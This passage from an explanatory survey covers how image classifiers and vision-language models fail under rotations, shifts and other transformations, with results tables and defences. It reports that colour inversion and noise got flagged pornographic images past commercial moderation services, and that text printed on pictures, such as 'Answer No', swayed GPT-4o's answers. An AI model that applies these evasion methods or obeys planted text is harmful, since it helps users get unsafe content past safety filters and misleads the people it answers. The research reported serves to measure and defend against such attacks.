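That range is wider than the 30° in the table, but the guarantee is weaker. The system estimates p₁ and p₂ from random samples, so it has a small chance of certifying an image whose label an attack could change. Yang and colleagues also note that smoothing can require up to 10,000 runs of the network for each image, whereas a network certified with interval bounds needs only one run per image when in use.

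### Networks that ignore rotation

Another approach is to build the tolerance into the network. A classifier f is invariant to rotation if f(Rx) = f(x) for every rotation R. For quarter turns, averaging is enough:

g(x) = ¼ · (h(x) + h(R₉₀x) + h(R₁₈₀x) + h(R₂₇₀x))

Turning x by 90° only changes the order of the four terms, so g gives exactly the same scores for any h. Quarter turns of a square image need no interpolation. At other angles, interpolation makes the invariance approximate.

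Full invariance is too strong a requirement for digits, because g must give a 6 the same scores after it is turned upside down and looks like a 9. If every 9 were exactly an upside-down 6, an invariant classifier could do no better than guess between them. These two classes make up about a fifth of all digits, so it would misclassify about 10% of the test set, far more than the 1.53% error that the best training method leaves under the full grid. The actual error rate could be lower, because some handwritten 9s differ from an upside-down 6, for example by having a straight stem.

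When the input to an equivariant network turns, the network's internal maps turn with it, so later layers can still use the angle. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) used such a network to predict how far an MNIST digit had been rotated. The certificates covered small pixel changes, not rotations, with an average certified size of 0.210 for a tolerance of 10° in the predicted angle. A sorting system could use this kind of prediction to turn each digit upright before classifying it, but it would still have to decide whether a shape is an upright 9 or an upside-down 6.

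Averaging the class probabilities over a limited range of rotations, such as −30° to 30°, still lets the classifier distinguish a 6 from a 9, because a half turn replaces every angle in the average. If the attacker turns the image by only 10°, a sixth of the angles are replaced. Ignoring interpolation error, no class's average probability can then change by more than 1/6, so the prediction cannot change if the leading class is ahead by more than 1/3.

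## What carries over from digits to larger systems

Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits nearly solved the problem on MNIST, raising accuracy under the full grid attack from 26.02% to 95.79%. The same attack also works on photographs, but this training helps much less there.

### The same grid on photographs

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 (ten classes, 32×32-pixel images) and ImageNet (1,000 classes, 299×299-pixel images). The attack again rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Both classifiers were standard ResNets.

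| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search, shift only | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Grid search, rotation only | 24.71% | 44.98% |
| Grid search, both | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient search does even worse here than on digits. It fools the CIFAR-10 network slightly less often than a single random try does.

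Among images classified correctly at first, the full grid search fools the network on 97.0% for CIFAR-10, 73.8% for MNIST and 58.6% for ImageNet. The ImageNet network looks more robust than the digit classifier, but two details of the experiment favour it. Standard ImageNet training already uses random crops, which move the object around the frame, while the MNIST network was trained without them. When the ImageNet network was also trained without crops, its accuracy under the grid search was 16.52% and the attack's success rate was 76.7%. The grid is also much coarser on ImageNet, because it tries five shifts along each axis on both datasets, and these are 12 pixels apart on ImageNet but 1.5 on MNIST. The search therefore probably misses more failures on ImageNet.

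Rotating a photograph also pushes its corners out of the frame, so the network might fail only because less of the object is visible. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each photograph on a larger black canvas and trained new networks on the padded images. Nothing left the frame, but accuracy under the grid was still only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

The next table shows how well the defences worked, with "wider range" meaning the same as on MNIST.

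| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, full grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, full grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Augmentation, attack range | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Augmentation, wider range | 88.83% | 61.69% | 66.19% | 33.86% |
| Worst-of-10, attack range | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 91.00% | 71.15% | 74.64% | 50.23% |

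On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy under attack by at most 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points. The drop in clean accuracy offset part of the benefit, since the attack's success rate on initially correct images fell from 58.6% to 50.1%. Worst-of-10 training over the attack range did much better without lowering clean accuracy. Adding a vote over several transformed copies of each image raised the best accuracy under attack to about 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, compared with 98% on MNIST. The defences rank in the same order on all three datasets, but on ImageNet even the best one leaves nearly half of the attacked images misclassified.

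L∞ training again gave little protection. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 6.02% accuracy under the full grid, slightly more than the standard network. On MNIST, the L∞-trained network did far worse than the standard one, so the harm from L∞ training may be specific to digits or to the networks tested.

### What makes MNIST unusual

Results for pixel-norm attacks on MNIST are a poor guide to other images. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier can resist L∞ changes by thresholding. In a photograph, intermediate values carry much of the information, and thresholding would destroy it. The usual bound is accordingly larger on MNIST, at about 76 grey steps per pixel, compared with 8 in the ImageNet attacks described earlier.

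The digits in MNIST were also deliberately centred, so a shift attack tests a network on variation in position that it hardly saw in training. Photographs show objects in many positions, yet shifts alone fooled the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks more often than the MNIST network.

Each MNIST image contains one digit on a blank background, so a small rotation or shift moves the digit and changes nothing else. Rotating a photograph digitally adds black wedges at the corners, and turning the camera slightly brings new scenery into view on one side. A defence has to handle these changes as well as the object's movement.

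How well augmentation works probably depends more on the variety within each class than on the number of classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, yet augmentation worked well on MNIST and left about 41% of CIFAR-10 images misclassified under the grid. A tilted 4 is still a few strokes on black, whereas a class of photographs includes different objects, backgrounds and lighting, and the network has to learn to recognize all of them at every angle.

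Digits are harder in one respect, because tilting a digit can make it look like another, while a dog tilted by 30° is still a dog. Success rates for rotation attacks on photographs therefore need less correction than those on digits for images whose true label has changed.

### One-pixel shifts in large models

Larger training sets haven't removed the sensitivity to shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested several models, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which are general-purpose image models trained on very large collections of pictures. They cut a 224×224 crop from each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, sized 256×256, and moved the crop by one pixel. One row or column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters, as when a camera turns very slightly. Relative to the image's width, a one-pixel shift here is about an eighth of a pixel on MNIST.

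The table shows how often the worst permitted one-pixel shift changed the class label and how often it changed the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour is the image, out of 1,300 of the same class, that the model represents as most similar to the input.

| Model | Nearest neighbour changed | Class label changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 13.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.0% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 37.6% | 6.6% |

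The paper's headline figure is that a one-pixel shift changes the nearest neighbour of about 40% of images. This test is sensitive because a class may contain several almost equally similar pictures, and swapping one picture of a golf ball for another does not harm classification. The rates of label change are closer to an attack success rate, although they also count changes from a wrong label to the right one. For DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift changed the label 2.4% of the time, and the worst shift of up to 5 pixels changed it on 13.7% of images.

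Their remedy does for photographs roughly what centring does for digits, by letting the content of the picture determine its position:

1. Compute a score for every 140×140 crop of the image, using a fixed filter.
2. Pick the crop with the highest score, provided that it also beats its eight neighbours.
3. Give only that crop to the model.

If the picture moves by one pixel, the same crop usually wins, and the model receives exactly the same input as before. The filter doesn't have to find the object. Even a random filter works, as long as it always gives the same crop the same score. For images of n×n pixels, crops of k×k pixels and shifts of up to Δ, Shifman and Weiss prove that

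chance that the attacker changes the output ≤ 1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

The proof assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. With n = 224 and k = 140, the limit is 9% for a one-pixel shift but 58% for a nine-pixel shift. In the experiments, the method reduced DINOv2's nearest-neighbour changes from 37.6% to about 5% and its label changes to about 1.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%. It handles only shifts by whole pixels, so it offers no guarantee against rotation.

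### Filters for uploaded images

In content moderation, attackers control the image file and have an obvious reason to fool the classifier. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) tested three commercial services that flag unsafe images: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. The researchers sent about 600,000 queries and used seven simple transformations. Two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise had adjustable strength, while greyscale conversion, colour inversion and swapped colour channels were fixed. None of the transformations required knowledge of the service's model.

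Amazon flagged 962 of the 1,000 pornographic images before the change, Google flagged 985 and OpenAI flagged 912. The success rates for each service cover only the images it flagged.

| Transformation | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Black and white specks, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

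For the last row, Alecci and colleagues gave each image the strongest noise that kept its structural similarity to the original at 0.6 or more, where 1 means identical. An attacker who also tried weaker settings and new random draws would succeed at least as often. Without a limit on similarity, some strength of Gaussian noise got every flagged image past OpenAI's service, but the noise may then have hidden the content.

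The researchers state that the altered images remained recognizable to people, but they rely on their own judgement and the similarity score, and used no panel of human judges. The claim is easy to accept for colour inversion and greyscale conversion, which preserve every outline, but it is less certain for heavy noise.

OpenAI's service was easier to fool on other material. Inverting the colours got 34.66% of flagged images past it in a set covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, and 21.47% in a set of memes. These rates may be too high, because the study took the service's first decision as correct. If the service wrongly flagged a harmless meme and then correctly labelled the inverted version "safe", the study counted that as a successful attack. This problem affects the comparison on pornographic images less.

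An inverted photograph looks strange, which matters if the attacker has to avoid suspicion. An attacker who only wants to get the content onto a platform may not care. Gilmer and colleagues described this case as delivering required content in any form, and it gives the attacker more freedom than most digit experiments do.

### Traffic signs outdoors

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, attacked real traffic signs by projecting patterns onto them in near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record. The attack's success rate was 100% at best across various lighting conditions, distances and angles, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attack assumes a camera without an infrared filter. The researchers also built a detector for these patterns, with an F1-score (a combined measure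 of missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%.

The experiment shows that a pattern optimised against a classifier can still fool it when a camera captures the pattern on a physical object. The attacker needed the classifier's output probabilities to design the pattern, so this attack requires more access than tilting a digit. It seems that no one has yet run the corresponding test for handwritten digits, in which an attacked digit is written, scanned and classified.

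### Models that answer questions about images

Many current systems read images with vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) rotated pictures by 30° in each direction and shifted them sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one of the two rotations changed GPT-4o's answer on 15% of 560 images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer on 16%. At least one of the eight shifts changed their answers on 19% and 17% of the images, respectively.

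Some answers should change, because some questions depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Shifting a picture, however, rarely changes the correct answer. Failures under shifts also cluster in certain images, as they do on MNIST. GPT-4o changed its answer on about 8% of the individual shifted pictures. If those changes were independent, at least one of eight shifts would change the answer for about 49% of images, but this happened for only 19%.

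Rotation affects images of text more than general images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, rotation changed an answer on 26% of document images and 14% of images in a general test. Rosenfeld and colleagues also printed short instructions such as "Answer 'No'" across the pictures, which changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers on 92% of images. A plain digit classifier doesn't have this weakness because it can't follow written instructions.

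Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested open models from four families on 49 kinds of change. On a general question set where nine models scored between 85% and 91%, strong elastic distortion, which bends the picture unevenly, lowered scores by 23 to 29 points, and strong upsampling lowered them by 26 to 34. Reflecting the picture top to bottom lowered scores by 10.3 points on average and inverting its colours by 10.1, while the strongest JPEG compression lowered them by less than 1 point in the two families with detailed figures. Ordinary rotation was never among the five most harmful changes for any model on this set. Two versions that reason at length before answering were no more robust to upsampling than the plain ones. These are average-case figures, and nobody checked whether people could still answer the questions after the strongest distortions.

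A model might be able to straighten a picture before reading it, but only if it can tell which way is up. In *RotBench* (2025), Niu, Cho and colleagues found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably tell a clockwise quarter turn from a counterclockwise one. People were right more than 97% of the time.

The closest evidence for handwriting comes from *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), which tested whether models could tell if two images showed the same character. The models were right 99.04% of the time when the two images of handwritten English characters were identical, but they often failed when one image was a rotated copy of the other. They did best on photographs and worst on symbolic sketches, so simple drawings aren't necessarily easier for these models.

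The newest models are considerably better at visual reasoning. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on 24 synthetic tasks that include matching and transforming shapes, and 80.6% on examples from a different distribution. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%. Those tasks don't measure whether a small rotation changes a model's answer, and there appears to be no published grid search over rotated handwritten digits for any of these models. Running the original 775 settings on 100 digits would take 77,500 queries, about an eighth of the number in the moderation study.
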